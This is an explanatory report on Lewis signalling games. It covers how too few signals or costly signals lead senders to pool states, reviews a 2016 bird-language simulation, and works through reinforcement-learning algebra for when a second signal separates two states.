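# How too few signals make senders and receivers look as if they categorise

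## Signalling games, learning from reward, and what counts as a category

A signalling game is a mathematical model of communication between two players. The sender sees what state the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both do well if the act suits the state and badly if it does not. The games come from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), a philosophical study of how words can have conventional meanings without anyone explicitly agreeing on them. Biologists, economists and linguists have since taken up signalling games.

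In the simplest games the players have one signal for each state. If they have fewer, some states must share a signal, and an observer will see the players treat different situations alike, much as English speakers call both a wren and an ostrich a "bird". The players then look as if they have categories, though each may have learned only a few habits about what to do when.

### The game with two states

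Lewis's best-known example is the warning that the sexton of Boston's Old North Church gave Paul Revere. The sexton can see what the British army is doing and hang lanterns in the belfry. Revere can see only the lanterns, but he can organise the defence. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* reduces the story to two states (the British come by land or by sea), two signals (one lantern or two) and two acts (defend against a land attack or a sea attack). Both men earn 1 if the defence matches the attack and 0 otherwise. Because they always earn the same, neither has any reason to mislead the other.

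The lanterns have no meaning at first. One lantern does not resemble a march over land, and "one if by sea, two if by land" would have worked just as well. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2008) generalises this point in *Signals*. If a sender's rule and a receiver's rule work together, swapping the signals in both rules produces a new pair that earns the same payoff. The game therefore gives no reason to prefer one code to the other.

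With only two states, it is easy to list every possibility. A sender's rule gives a signal for each state and a receiver's rule gives an act for each signal, so each player has four rules to choose from. The table shows how often the act is right when the signals are A and B and the two states are equally likely.

| Sender's rule | A → act 1, B → act 2 | A → act 2, B → act 1 | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
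|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 → A, state 2 → B | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| State 1 → B, state 2 → A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A pair of rules is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could score higher by changing only their own rule. The two pairs that score 1 are equilibria, and Lewis called them signalling systems. In a signalling system, each state has its own signal and each signal leads to the right act.

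Pooling, in which the sender uses the same signal in several states, can also be an equilibrium. If the sender always sends A, the receiver learns nothing about the state and may as well always do act 1. The sender then gains nothing by telling the states apart, so neither has a reason to change, and they succeed half the time.

What separates the two kinds of equilibrium is the price of a lone change. A player who departs from a signalling system loses by it. A player who departs from a pooling equilibrium loses nothing, so in a population of such players a few oddities can survive. For this reason, according to Skyrms's *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* (2008), only signalling systems are evolutionarily stable when states, signals and acts are equal in number. (An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare alternative can invade once everyone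 uses it.)

With three or more states there is also partial pooling, in which some states share a signal and others do not. Skyrms gives an example with three states and three signals. The sender uses signal 3 in state 1, uses signal 1 in both state 2 and state 3, and never uses signal 2. The receiver responds to signal 3 with act 1 and to any other signal with act 3, so state 2 always gets the wrong act. Neither player can fix this alone. If the sender tries signal 2 in state 2, the receiver still responds with act 3. If the receiver changes its response to signal 2, the change has no effect because the sender never sends that signal. Players can therefore use one signal for two states even when another signal is unused, so a shared signal doesn't show that there were too few signals.

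### Habits in place of reasoning

Lewis's players are rational and think about each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), Lewis counts a regularity as a convention only if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and all this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis describes someone who conforms to a language without having a reason, such as a small child, as "not party to the convention".

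Honeybees would fail the same test. They dance to signal the distance and direction of nectar, and Lepore and Stone observe that there is no need to suppose a bee reasons from expectations about other bees. Something other than reasoning must therefore keep the code stable.

Skyrms dropped Lewis's demanding assumptions of rational choice and common knowledge. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, date the change to Skyrms's 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*, which showed that natural selection could produce Lewis's signalling without them. On this approach, the effect of a pair of rules matters, whatever the agents prefer or believe. Any process that keeps successful behaviour and discards the rest can play the role of selection. Planer and Godfrey-Smith list four, in rising order of the intelligence they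 require: biological evolution, reinforcement learning, imitation of the successful, and rational choice, which Lewis had assumed.

How much of Lewis's account survives this is debatable. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) takes its core to be that conventions are arbitrary solutions to coordination problems in groups, and later work keeps that core. Cedric Paternotte, reviewing the published *Signals*, is less satisfied. He asks why philosophers define conventions by such an elaborate set of beliefs about beliefs if undemanding processes can produce them, and finds that Skyrms raises this question but doesn't answer it.

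The simplest learning process in this literature is urn learning, also called Roth–Erev reinforcement. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes it for the two-state game. The sender has one urn for each state, holding balls marked A and B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, holding balls marked act 1 and act 2. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. To choose, each player draws a ball at random from the urn for the current state or signal, then puts it back. If the act is right, each player adds another ball of the kind just drawn to the same urn. If the act is wrong, the urns stay as they are.

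Here are four plays, with made-up but perfectly ordinary draws. The last four columns give the contents of the urns after each play.

| Play | State | Signal | Act | State 1 urn (A, B) | State 2 urn (A, B) | Signal A urn (act 1, act 2) | Signal B urn (act 1, act 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | A | 1 (right) | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
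| 2 | 2 | A | 1 (wrong) | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 2 | B | 2 (right) | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1 (right) | 3, 1 | 1, 2 | 3, 1 | 1, 2 |

The first play succeeds by chance, since the sender was equally likely to draw A or B and the receiver equally likely to draw either act. In the second play the sender happens to use A for state 2. Because of the earlier success, the receiver now responds to A with act 1 with probability 2/3, which makes this new use of A more likely to fail. In the third play B works for state 2. By the fourth, the sender draws A in state 1 with probability 2/3, and the receiver responds with act 1 with probability 2/3. After the four plays, the chance of success on the next play has risen from 50% to about 59%.

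If the first lucky draw had been B, the players would have started towards the opposite code. Learning also slows down, because each new ball changes the probabilities less than the one before. The first reward raised the chance of A in state 1 from 1/2 to 2/3, but the second raised it only from 2/3 to 3/4.

Urn learners have no overall plan. A sender has a separate urn for each state, so its choices in state 1 depend only on what has been rewarded in state 1. Skyrms contrasts this model with one that rewards a complete rule, such as "A in state 1 and B in state 2", and objects that the modeller has then already done some of the learners' work. Mathematicians have proved that urn learners still end up in a signalling system when there are two equally likely states.

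Replicator dynamics is the corresponding model for a large population. A rule's share grows when its users earn a higher payoff than the population average and shrinks when they earn a lower one. The equation is dx/dt = x(W − W̄), where x is the share of players who use the rule, W is their average payoff and W̄ is the average payoff for the whole population. The share can grow because the rule's users have more offspring or because they attract more imitators.

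In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues had small groups play signalling games and found that they could quickly settle on meanings without any explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the players' behaviour fitted the predictions of replicator dynamics well. It also reports an objection from the economist Robert Sugden that such models implicitly assume the players already agree on which past occasions are like the present one. In the urn model, for example, the modeller gives the sender one urn labelled for state 1 and another for state 2, and so has already decided that the sender can tell those states apart. If the sender later uses one signal for both, the reason cannot be that it is unable to distinguish them.

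### Fewer signals than states

Lewis's general definition of a signalling game, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes at least as many signals as states. The full lantern story has three states, since the British may also stay at home, and three signals: no lantern, one or two. Lewis did not study signal shortage, in which there are fewer signals than states. Some papers call this an informational bottleneck.

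A car horn is an everyday example. The driver behind may want to tell the driver in front that the light has turned green, that the boot is open, or that the car is rolling backwards. The right responses are to drive off, pull over and brake, respectively. The driver behind knows which of the three it is, but the horn makes only one sound.

Vocabularies can be small for several reasons. Bodies limit the sounds that a species can make and hear. Lewis remarks that no human language relies on ultrasonic whistles, and that this has nothing to do with convention. Noise reduces the number of usable signals further, because two calls that differ on a still day may be indistinguishable in wind. Memory is another limit. In the urn model, each extra signal adds a new kind of ball to every sender urn and a new urn for the receiver, so with ten states and ten acts it adds twenty numbers to keep track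 of. A rare signal also has few chances to be reinforced.

Costs can have a similar effect even when a second signal is available. Skyrms works through a two-state game in which state 1 comes up a third of the time, signal 1 costs the sender 0.3, signal 2 is free, and paying attention costs the receiver 0.1. If the sender always sends the free signal and the receiver always does act 2, each earns 2/3 on average. With a signalling system that reserves the costly signal for the rarer state, each would earn 0.9. But a player who changes alone, whether by sending the costly signal or by starting to pay attention, incurs the cost and gains nothing, so both are stuck using one signal.

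Having too few signals makes no difference to untrained players, because they are guessing. In NetLogo's *Signaling Game* simulation, their chance of success starts at 50% with two states and 25% with four, however many signals there are. The shortage later limits how often players can succeed. If each state needs a different act, a receiver who always answers a given signal with the same act can respond correctly to only one state per signal.

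A sender with more states than signals, and a fixed signal for each state, has to pool, which means using the same signal for several states. Fukunoue and Narikiyo (2016), in *Early Evolution of Bird-Type Language without Grammar*, call this many-to-one link from states to signals "degeneracy" and attribute it to a poor vocabulary. Every fixed rule for choosing signals partitions the states into groups, one for each signal in use. In a signalling system each group contains a single state, and under total pooling one group contains all the states.

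### Two claims about a group

Suppose a sender uses signal A in states 1 and 2 and signal B in state 3. One could claim that the sender's behaviour groups states 1 and 2. Anyone with a record of the plays can check this by listing the signal that followed each state.

Saying that an agent represents the group is a further claim. It means that something in the sender or receiver stands for "state 1 or state 2" as such, beyond what the player does about each state or signal. A record of past plays may not show whether this is true, because two very different senders could have produced it. One sender has separate habits for state 1 and state 2 that happen to use the same signal. The other first works out which group the present state belongs to and then sends that group's signal.

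An apparent category is a group of states that an observer infers from how players use signals, whether or not any player represents the group. The term comes from Fukunoue and Narikiyo, who wrote of their simulated agents that "they do not know categories but we see categories there". The definition used here is more cautious than their statement because it leaves open whether the agents know categories.

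The signalling game also leaves open whether the players have a mental language. Skyrms considers it a virtue of Lewis's set-up that one can define a signalling system without giving them one. He adds that they may still have one, since the state the sender observes might be "What I want to communicate". The same pair of rules can describe two bacteria or two people, though an account of a mental life is plausible only for the people.

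## Two similar states and one signal in the bird-language simulation of 2016

The idea of an apparent category comes from the last of four simulations by Fukunoue and Narikiyo, two physicists at Kyushu University who wanted to explain how language could begin among animals of little intelligence. They review two hypotheses about how birds learn to sing. Under the word-first hypothesis, birds combine words that already have meanings into sentences, so they must be able to form categories and relate them. Under the sentence-first hypothesis, a whole song is tied to a whole situation, and birds must later be able to compare songs and pick out the phrases they share. Fukunoue and Narikiyo asked what animals with neither ability could do. They had in mind an extinct animal with one of the first languages on Earth, because they think living birds have become too wise to be the model.

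In the first three simulations, two-phrase songs pass from parent to child and around a group. Copying errors produce variants that may take on slightly different meanings, which suggests that new signals arise as altered copies of old ones.

### One signal becomes two

The fourth simulation starts from a three-stage scenario in which two similar states call for different acts. Suppose, for example, that a bird finds either a little food or a lot. A listener should come alone if there is a little and bring the flock if there is a lot.

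| Stage | State | Signal | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Intermediate | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Final | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At first the sender has only signal 1 for both states. Its preferred act is sometimes act 1 and sometimes act 2, and the receiver performs one or the other "without confidence". The receiver often performs an act the sender does not prefer, which Fukunoue and Narikiyo describe as frustration among the agents. Then a second signal appears, and for a while the agents use both signals in both states. Through feedback from successes and failures, they eventually come to use signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2.

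In this scenario the two states are grouped from the start, as a by-product of sharing one signal, and the agents then separate them. One would expect an animal to meet separate things first, notice what they have in common, and then group them. Fukunoue and Narikiyo write that the agents "do not form a group but differentiate the states in it", and they call the initial degeneracy a "pre-category".

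An observer could see a category at two stages. In the initial stage, the evidence is that the two similar states share a signal. In the final stage, each state has its own signal, so a record of which signal followed which state no longer groups them. Fukunoue and Narikiyo still expect a category to be visible, because they think similar states will have ended up with similar signals as a result of once sharing one.

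### The model

The computer model has one sender and one receiver. Eight probabilities describe everything they do. The starting values are in the table.

| Situation | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Sender in state 1 | Signal 1: r₁ = 0.7 | Signal 2: r₂ = 0.3 |
| Sender in state 2 | Signal 1: r₃ = 0.7 | Signal 2: r₄ = 0.3 |
| Receiver on signal 1 | Act 1: r₅ = 0.7 | Act 2: r₆ = 0.3 |
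| Receiver on signal 2 | Act 1: r₇ = 0.5 | Act 2: r₈ = 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1, so four numbers are enough to fix all eight. Each of the four depends on a score x through the formula r = ½[1 + tanh(x/2)]. Because tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, a score of 0 gives a probability of one half, a large positive score gives one near 1, and a large negative score gives one near 0.

On each play, the computer picks state 1 or 2 at random, the sender signals, the receiver acts, and the scores change. Unlike urn learners, these agents do not learn more slowly with experience, because a reward of a given size always multiplies the odds of the rewarded choice by the same factor.

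The size of the reward depends on the whole route from state to act. In the table, "reward" means how far the sender's and receiver's scores each move in favour of the choices they have just made.

| State | Signal | Act | Is the act right? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.64 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | No | 0.08 |
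| 2 | 1 | 2 | Yes | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No | 0.16 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.32 |

After 100 plays the agents had largely reached the final stage. Fukunoue and Narikiyo report that the agents' behaviour was "not error free" but had converged to a new pattern in which signal 2 made it possible to distinguish the states. They attribute this to "repeated feedback under the bias", where the bias is the unequal rewards.

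Small errors matter more than they may seem to, because a play usually succeeds only if both agents follow the code. If every habit were 90% reliable, the act would be right 82% of the time.

### The starting point

The stated starting values are inconsistent. Fukunoue and Narikiyo set three of the scores to 0.42 to get probabilities of about 0.7, but their formula turns 0.42 into 0.60. To get 0.7, they would need a score of 0.85, or the same formula without the division by two.

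The discrepancy affects the speed of learning. If the first play succeeds in state 1 with signal 1, the chance of signal 1 in state 1 rises from 0.60 to 0.74 with the formula and score as printed, from 0.70 to 0.82 with the corrected score, and from 0.70 to 0.89 with the corrected formula. The calculations below start from 0.7, as the authors intended.

With those values the agents begin at chance. The receiver does the right act with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64 in state 1 and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.36 in state 2. The average is one half, which a receiver could match by ignoring the signals. The agents do no better because the sender uses the two signals in the same proportions in both states, so neither signal carries information about the state. The receiver's leaning towards act 1 raises the success rate in state 1 by as much as it lowers it in state 2.

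The simulation begins in the intermediate stage of the scenario, because the sender already uses signal 2 on 30% of plays. Fukunoue and Narikiyo treat these uses as errors in communication. The arrival of a new signal, which starts the scenario, therefore happens before the first play. The starting point does resemble the initial stage in one respect, since the receiver is at one half, as it would be if the sender had only one signal.

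Changing the starting scores would not fix this. Since tanh never reaches 1, no finite score can give signal 2 a probability of zero, and the model cannot represent a signal that doesn't exist yet. Skyrms, whose scheme Fukunoue and Narikiyo describe as similar to theirs, treats the invention of signals as a separate process with its own mathematical model.

The simulation therefore has no shortage of signals. There are two states and two signals throughout, and the agents start with an uninformative habit that they could drop at any time. In the scenario, a poor vocabulary causes the grouping, but in the model only the starting scores do.

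### How the rewards shape the outcome

Because the rewards are unequal, the two possible codes earn different average rewards even when every act is right. Using signal 1 for state 1 and signal 2 for state 2 earns an average of (0.64 + 0.32)/2 = 0.48, while the opposite code earns only (0.16 + 0.24)/2 = 0.20. The agents ended up with the first code, which the starting values also favour, since the receiver already tends to answer signal 1 with act 1.

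In state 2, every play earns 0.08, a right act adds 0.16, and using signal 2 adds another 0.08. So the sender gets this last bonus for choosing signal 2 even if the receiver then does the wrong thing. The communication itself gives no reason for the bonus, because the wrong act is no more useful after one signal than after the other.

The rewards don't guarantee that the sender and receiver will learn to separate the two states, because wrong acts in state 2 also reinforce the choices that led to them. Suppose the sender uses signal 1 in state 2 and the receiver responds with act 1. Although this act is wrong, the sender becomes more likely to use signal 1 in state 2, and the receiver becomes more likely to respond to it with act 1. This helps keep the two states grouped together.

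On average, the first few plays in state 2 push the sender slightly in the wrong direction, towards signal 1. At the start, each use of signal 1 in state 2 earns an average of 0.7 × 0.08 + 0.3 × 0.24 = 0.128, and each use of signal 2 earns an average of 0.24. Signal 2 earns more per use, but the sender uses it less often. These two effects would balance if the sender chose signal 2 in state 2 about 35% of the time, but it does so only 30% of the time.

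The separation still happens because of how the receiver learns. From successes in state 1, the receiver soon learns to answer signal 1 with act 1 almost every time, and signal 1 then earns only about 0.08 per use in state 2. The balance point drops to 25%, below the sender's 30%, and the average push turns towards signal 2. If every score followed its average change, with the corrected starting score of 0.85, the sender would use signal 2 in state 2 more than half the time after roughly 50 plays. The reported convergence within 100 plays is therefore plausible.

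The margin is narrow, though. If signal 1 happened to succeed in state 2 in two early plays, the use of signal 2 in that state would fall from 30% to 21%. More such successes can leave the sender using signal 1 for both states, with even the failures reinforcing the habit. Fukunoue and Narikiyo don't report how often repeated runs reach the final stage.

A truly new signal would do much worse. If the sender used signal 2 on only 1% of plays in state 2, it would contribute about 0.002 per play, even with its higher reward per use, against about 0.13 for signal 1. The sender's habit of using signal 1 would grow stronger, and signal 2 would almost always die out. The decision to start signal 2 at 30% therefore matters, because with these rewards the agents would rarely separate the states without it.

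Learners can come to separate two states without a bonus for a particular signal or a reward for failure. Skyrms reports a proof that urn learners with two equally likely states reach a signalling system without either. If the receiver always answers signal 1 with act 1, then using signal 1 in state 2 never brings a reward, while signal 2 still has a chance of success. The proof does not carry over to tanh scores, where a few lucky plays can fix a habit before the alternatives have been tried enough.

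### Similar states and similar signals

In the model, "state 1" and "state 2" are only labels. Nothing would change if state 1 were a little food and state 2 an approaching storm. The small rewards for wrong acts in state 2 are not good evidence that the states are alike. If they were there because a response suited to one state is also of some use in the other, wrong acts in state 1 should earn something too, but they earn nothing.

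The signals are also labels. The model has no measure of how alike two signals are, and no step in the learning process could make them more alike. Fukunoue and Narikiyo nevertheless conclude that signals 1 and 2 are similar because the states are similar.

Researchers can test for such a pattern with topographic similarity. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) describes this as a measure of whether similar objects get similar messages. It is the rank correlation, over all pairs of objects, between how similar two objects are and how similar their messages are. A code that gives unrelated messages to nearly identical objects, like a lookup table, would score close to 0. Two states make only one pair, and a correlation needs more than one. Even if the model gave each signal a sound or a shape, it would need more states before anyone could test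 the claim.

The fourth simulation includes no copying, and its second signal is there from the start, so the resemblance cannot come from the process in the earlier simulations. Copying would otherwise be a reasonable explanation. If signal 2 had begun as a miscopied version of signal 1, the two would sound alike, an observer might guess that they had once been the same call, and a category could remain visible after separation.

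By the final stage, the agents no longer appear to put the two states in one category. They respond to each state with a different signal and a different act, so an observer could not tell from their behaviour that the two states had ever shared a signal.

### Differentiation without a prior group

The central claim is that agents can separate the members of a group without ever forming the group, and the model shows clearly how this could work. The claim does not depend on similar signals.

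The sender has one score for state 1 and another for state 2. Both start at the same value, so the sender behaves alike in the two states, but no part of it treats them as a group. A play in state 1 never changes the sender's score for state 2. The two states affect each other only through the receiver, whose response to signal 1 depends on what happened after that signal in both states. When the sender's scores diverge, its behaviour changes, but it isn't splitting up a group it had formed earlier.

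However, the sender lacks a group because Fukunoue and Narikiyo built it with two scores, so this is not a finding of the simulation. A sender that started with a single score for both states and acquired a second one later would behave exactly the same in the early plays. The simulation supports the statement that agents "do not need category to communicate", because it is an example of communication without one. It gives no evidence about whether any real animal's shared call works like this.

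The agents in another model do hold categories. *Cultural route to the emergence of linguistic categories*, by Puglisi, Baronchelli and Loreto, simulates a population whose members perceive objects as numbers between 0 and 1. Each agent begins with one nameless category that covers the whole range. When a speaker has to pick out one of two objects in the same category, it draws a boundary halfway between them. Both new categories inherit all the words of the old one, and each also gets a new word. If the old category had the words "green" and "olive", one new category might end up with "green", "olive" and "brown" and the other with "green", "olive" and "blue".

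This too is differentiation, and the inherited words are a trace of the earlier group, much as Fukunoue and Narikiyo imagined for their signals. But the agents of Puglisi and colleagues store category boundaries that apply to every number in the range, including numbers they have never encountered. The sender in the bird-language model stores no boundaries and would have no score for a third state. One signal can therefore give way to two whether or not the agent stores a category, so an observer who sees only the split cannot tell which kind of agent produced it.

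*The Embodied Crossmodal Self Forms Language and Interaction*, a review that draws here on the psychologist Mandler, notes that toddlers may call a fox a "dog" because they don't yet have the words to distinguish the two. On this account, their concepts are richer than their vocabulary, which catches up later. The sender in the simulation is in a similar position, since it can tell the two states apart before it has a separate signal for each.

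The parallel is limited, because the toddler didn't call spoons "dogs" even when it had no word for spoons. It calls foxes "dogs" because they look like dogs, so it already treats the two animals as alike. Fukunoue and Narikiyo assume from the outset that similar states share a signal. But their sender keeps a separate score for each state, so it would just as readily use one signal for any two states that happened to start with the same score.

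## When a second signal separates two states

The uneven rewards and starting values in the 2016 simulation make it hard to tell how much of the separation is due to the second signal. A simpler game, in which every correct act earns the same reward, isolates the signal's effect. The algebra below is original to this report except where a paper is cited, and is simple enough to check by hand.

### The success formula

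Two states are equally likely, and the sender has been using signal A for both. When signal B becomes available, the sender uses it with probability b₁ in state 1 and b₂ in state 2, and otherwise uses A. The receiver does act 1 with probability q after A and probability c after B, and otherwise does act 2. Act 1 is right in state 1 and act 2 in state 2.

The chance of success in each state is:

- State 1: (1 − b₁)q + b₁c = q + b₁(c − q)
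- State 2: (1 − b₂)(1 − q) + b₂(1 − c) = 1 − q − b₂(c − q)

Averaging the two gives

success = ½ + ½(b₁ − b₂)(c − q).

We can test this on the urn learners from the earlier four-play example. After the fourth play, their urns gave b₁ = 1/4, b₂ = 2/3, q = 3/4 and c = 1/3. The differences b₁ − b₂ and c − q both equal −5/12, so their product is 25/144 and the chance of success is ½ + 25/288, or about 59%, the same as we found earlier.

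The first difference, b₁ − b₂, measures how differently the sender uses B in the two states. The second, c − q, measures how differently the receiver responds to the two signals. If either is zero, success is exactly one half, so a new signal brings no benefit until both players have changed. A sender gains nothing from a perfect code while the receiver ignores the signals, and a receiver gains nothing from responding to B while the sender uses it equally often in both states.

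A second signal can also leave the sender and receiver worse off than one signal would. If the two differences have opposite signs, success falls below one half. In the extreme case, the sender uses B only for state 2, the receiver takes B to mean state 1, and every play fails.

### How small accidents grow

If u = b₁ − b₂ and v = c − q, success is ½ + ½uv. Pooling, where u and v are both zero, is a balance point. Around it, success rises in some directions and falls in others, like the ground around a mountain pass.

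Whether players stay there depends on how they learn. Suppose their habits follow the replicator dynamics, so that a choice with probability x becomes more likely at a rate of x(1 − x) times its advantage over the alternative. In state 1, B succeeds more often than A by v. In state 2, it succeeds less often by the same amount. Each state comes up half the time, so b₁ rises at the rate ½b₁(1 − b₁)v and b₂ falls at the rate ½b₂(1 − b₂)v. Near pooling, b₁ and b₂ are both close to some common value b, and the gap between them grows at the rate

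change in u = b(1 − b)v.

The receiver's side works the same way. When u is positive, B is more common in state 1, so rewards push the receiver towards act 1 after B and away from it after A. Near pooling,

change in v = q(1 − q)u.

Each difference therefore adds to the other. If both signals and both acts are equally common, both multipliers are ¼, so u + v grows exponentially and u − v shrinks exponentially. In the example below, the players start slightly at odds, with the sender leaning towards B in state 1 and the receiver leaning half as strongly towards taking B to mean state 2.

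| Time | u (sender) | v (receiver) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | −0.010 | 0.4999 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.5001 |
| 8 | 0.039 | 0.035 | 0.5007 |
| 12 | 0.101 | 0.100 | 0.5050 |

The receiver's lean soon reverses, because the sender's was stronger, and from then on both leans grow together until B means state 1. Reward amplifies a chance initial bias, and the starting sign of u + v determines which convention forms. If u + v had started at −0.01, B would have ended up meaning state 2. The success rate hardly changes in the meantime, so someone watching only that would miss the convention forming.

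Hofbauer and Huttegger (2008) reach the same conclusion in *Feasibility of communication in binary signaling games* for two large populations, one of senders and one of receivers, with a little random mutation. When the states are equally likely, the pooling point has exactly one direction in which small deviations grow, and almost every starting point leads close to a signalling system.

The growth depends on the signal being in use. Its rate is √[b(1 − b)q(1 − q)], which is ¼ when everything is evenly balanced. If the sender uses B on only 1% of plays, the rate is about a fifth of that, and if the sender never uses B, it is zero. In that case, even if the receiver is disposed to respond to B in the right way, it never gets to respond, so rewards can't strengthen the response. Growth can start only after an error, an experiment or random drift brings B into use.

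### The proof for urn learners

Urn learners are harder to analyse, because they learn from individual random draws and learn more slowly as their urns fill. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) nevertheless proved in *Learning to signal* that they always learn to separate two equally likely states. If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, the proportion of successful plays approaches 1 with probability 1, and the two possible codes are equally likely to emerge. Other starting contents can favour one code, but the learners still reach a signalling system as long as every urn starts with every kind of ball.

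The proof begins with a simplification. Whenever the sender gains an A ball for state 1, the receiver gains an act 1 ball for signal A, so the sender's four ball counts also fix the receiver's. Write 1A for the number of A balls in the sender's state 1 urn, and so on. The key quantity is

Q = (1A × 2B) − (1B × 2A),

which is zero when the sender uses the signals in the same proportions in both states. Argiento and colleagues show that success exceeds one half by Q²/2D, where D is the product of the totals in all four urns. In the four-play example, Q is 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and D is 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144, which again gives 25/288.

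This is the success formula in terms of balls. Urn learners who start with one ball of each kind can never be at odds like the players in the table, because their u and v are each −Q divided by a positive number and so always have the same sign. Their chance of success therefore never drops below one half. The first success changes Q from 0 to 1 or −1, which gives one code an advantage, though later luck can reverse it.

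On average, learning moves Q away from zero. The learners must therefore end up either in a signalling system or in some form of pooling, and the rest of the proof rules out pooling. If both signals remain in regular use, random draws keep moving Q off zero, and learning then moves it further away on average.

The difficult case is a signal that falls out of use, because the random disturbances shrink as it does. The proof compares this case with a Pólya urn, in which every drawn ball goes back with another of the same colour. The proportions in such an urn settle at some random value, but never at 0 or 1. The share of rewarded plays that use B behaves the same way, except that any average drift is towards one half. So B cannot die out among these learners, even if it starts as a single ball in each of the sender's urns.

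Learning can be slow even when it is guaranteed to approach a signalling system in the long run. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) ran the two-state game 1,000 times for a million plays each. The success rate was typically above 99.9%, but three runs were still below 80% and needed more time to approach a signalling system. The guarantee does not hold for three or more states, even when there are enough signals.

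### Similar states and costly signals

Two states may be similar in the sense that the act suited to one is also fairly good in the other. Suppose a wrong act earns s, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a right act still earns 1. The average payoff is then

(1 + s)/2 + ½(1 − s)uv.

Players who always pool earn (1 + s)/2, and players with a perfect code earn 1, so separation adds at most (1 − s)/2. Near pooling, the growth rates of u and v are also proportional to 1 − s. When s is 0.9, a perfect code adds 0.05 to the average payoff, and the initial differences take ten times as long to grow as when s is 0.

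Pooling is still unstable in this model under the replicator dynamics, so similarity alone delays separation but does not prevent it. The proof for urn learners assumes that a wrong act earns nothing, so it does not cover learners who also add balls after partial successes.

If using B lowers the sender's payoff, this can prevent separation. Suppose each use of B subtracts k from that payoff, while A subtracts nothing. A sender with a perfect code uses B half the time, so it loses k/2 on average. Separation therefore raises the sender's payoff only if (1 − s)/2 is greater than k/2, that is, if 1 − s > k.

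| Payoff for a wrong act (s) | Most that separation can gain, before costs | Highest cost per use of B worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Suppose sending B reduces the payoff by 0.2. Players would benefit from using B to separate two states in which a wrong act is useless, but not two states in which a wrong act is 90% as good as the right one. An observer would then see similar states sharing a signal and dissimilar states with separate signals, which looks very much like sensible categorisation. The payoffs alone can produce this pattern, without any player comparing the states. "Similar" here refers only to the consequences of acting wrongly, so two snakes that look identical would count as very different if one were deadly and the other edible.

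The extra cost of sending B, k, also makes it harder for a code to get started. B's advantage over A is (1 − s)v − k in state 1 and −(1 − s)v − k in state 2. Both are negative unless |v| is greater than k/(1 − s), so small chance differences in how the receiver responds to the two signals no longer grow. The sender gains from using B only if the receiver already responds quite differently to the two signals, even if both players would be better off with a full code.

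Jäger (2008), in *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals*, gives an example in which a correct act earns 1, a wrong act earns nothing, state 1 occurs 75% of the time, and the second signal costs 0.1. If the sender uses the free signal for both states and the receiver always responds to it with act 1, they earn 0.75 on average. They could earn 0.975 if the sender used the second signal only for state 2 and the receiver responded to it with act 2. But the sender gains by trying the second signal only if the receiver would respond with act 2 more than 10% of the time. Below that level, they continue to use only one signal, as in Skyrms's earlier example of a costly signal. Jäger proves that natural selection leads a sizeable set of starting populations to such outcomes, though random drift can eventually move them away.

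A possible historical case is the merger of long *a* and long *o* into long *o* in Proto-Germanic, the ancestor of English and German. This left long *a* unused, although speakers could presumably have used it. Old High German regained the sound several centuries later through an apparently unrelated change. Jäger offers this only as a hypothesis, and the example doesn't show that the gap disadvantaged speakers.

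Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, points out that when signals take no effort, staying silent can be one of them. An animal with a single call then has two signals, provided that others can respond to its silence. If calling takes effort, silence is the effortless signal A and the call is B. Huttegger suggests that a population might then remain silent, because calling is wasted effort when few others respond.

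### When one state is more common

So far, a receiver who ignored the signals succeeded half the time. If state 1 has probability p above one half, a receiver who always does act 1 succeeds with probability p, which may be hard to improve on.

Suppose the receiver considers responding to B with act 2 instead. This gains a success whenever the sender uses B in state 2, which happens with probability (1 − p)b₂, and loses one whenever the sender uses B in state 1, which happens with probability pb₁. The change pays only if

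b₂/b₁ > p/(1 − p).

The receiver gains by responding to B only if B makes state 2 more likely than state 1. When p is 0.9, the sender must therefore be more than nine times as likely to use B in state 2 as in state 1. If it uses B 60% of the time in state 2 and 10% of the time in state 1, B carries a good deal of information, but a receiver who acts on it succeeds only 87% of the time, compared with 90% for one who ignores it. Small differences in the sender's behaviour no longer give the receiver a reason to respond, so the mutual growth of u and v can't begin.

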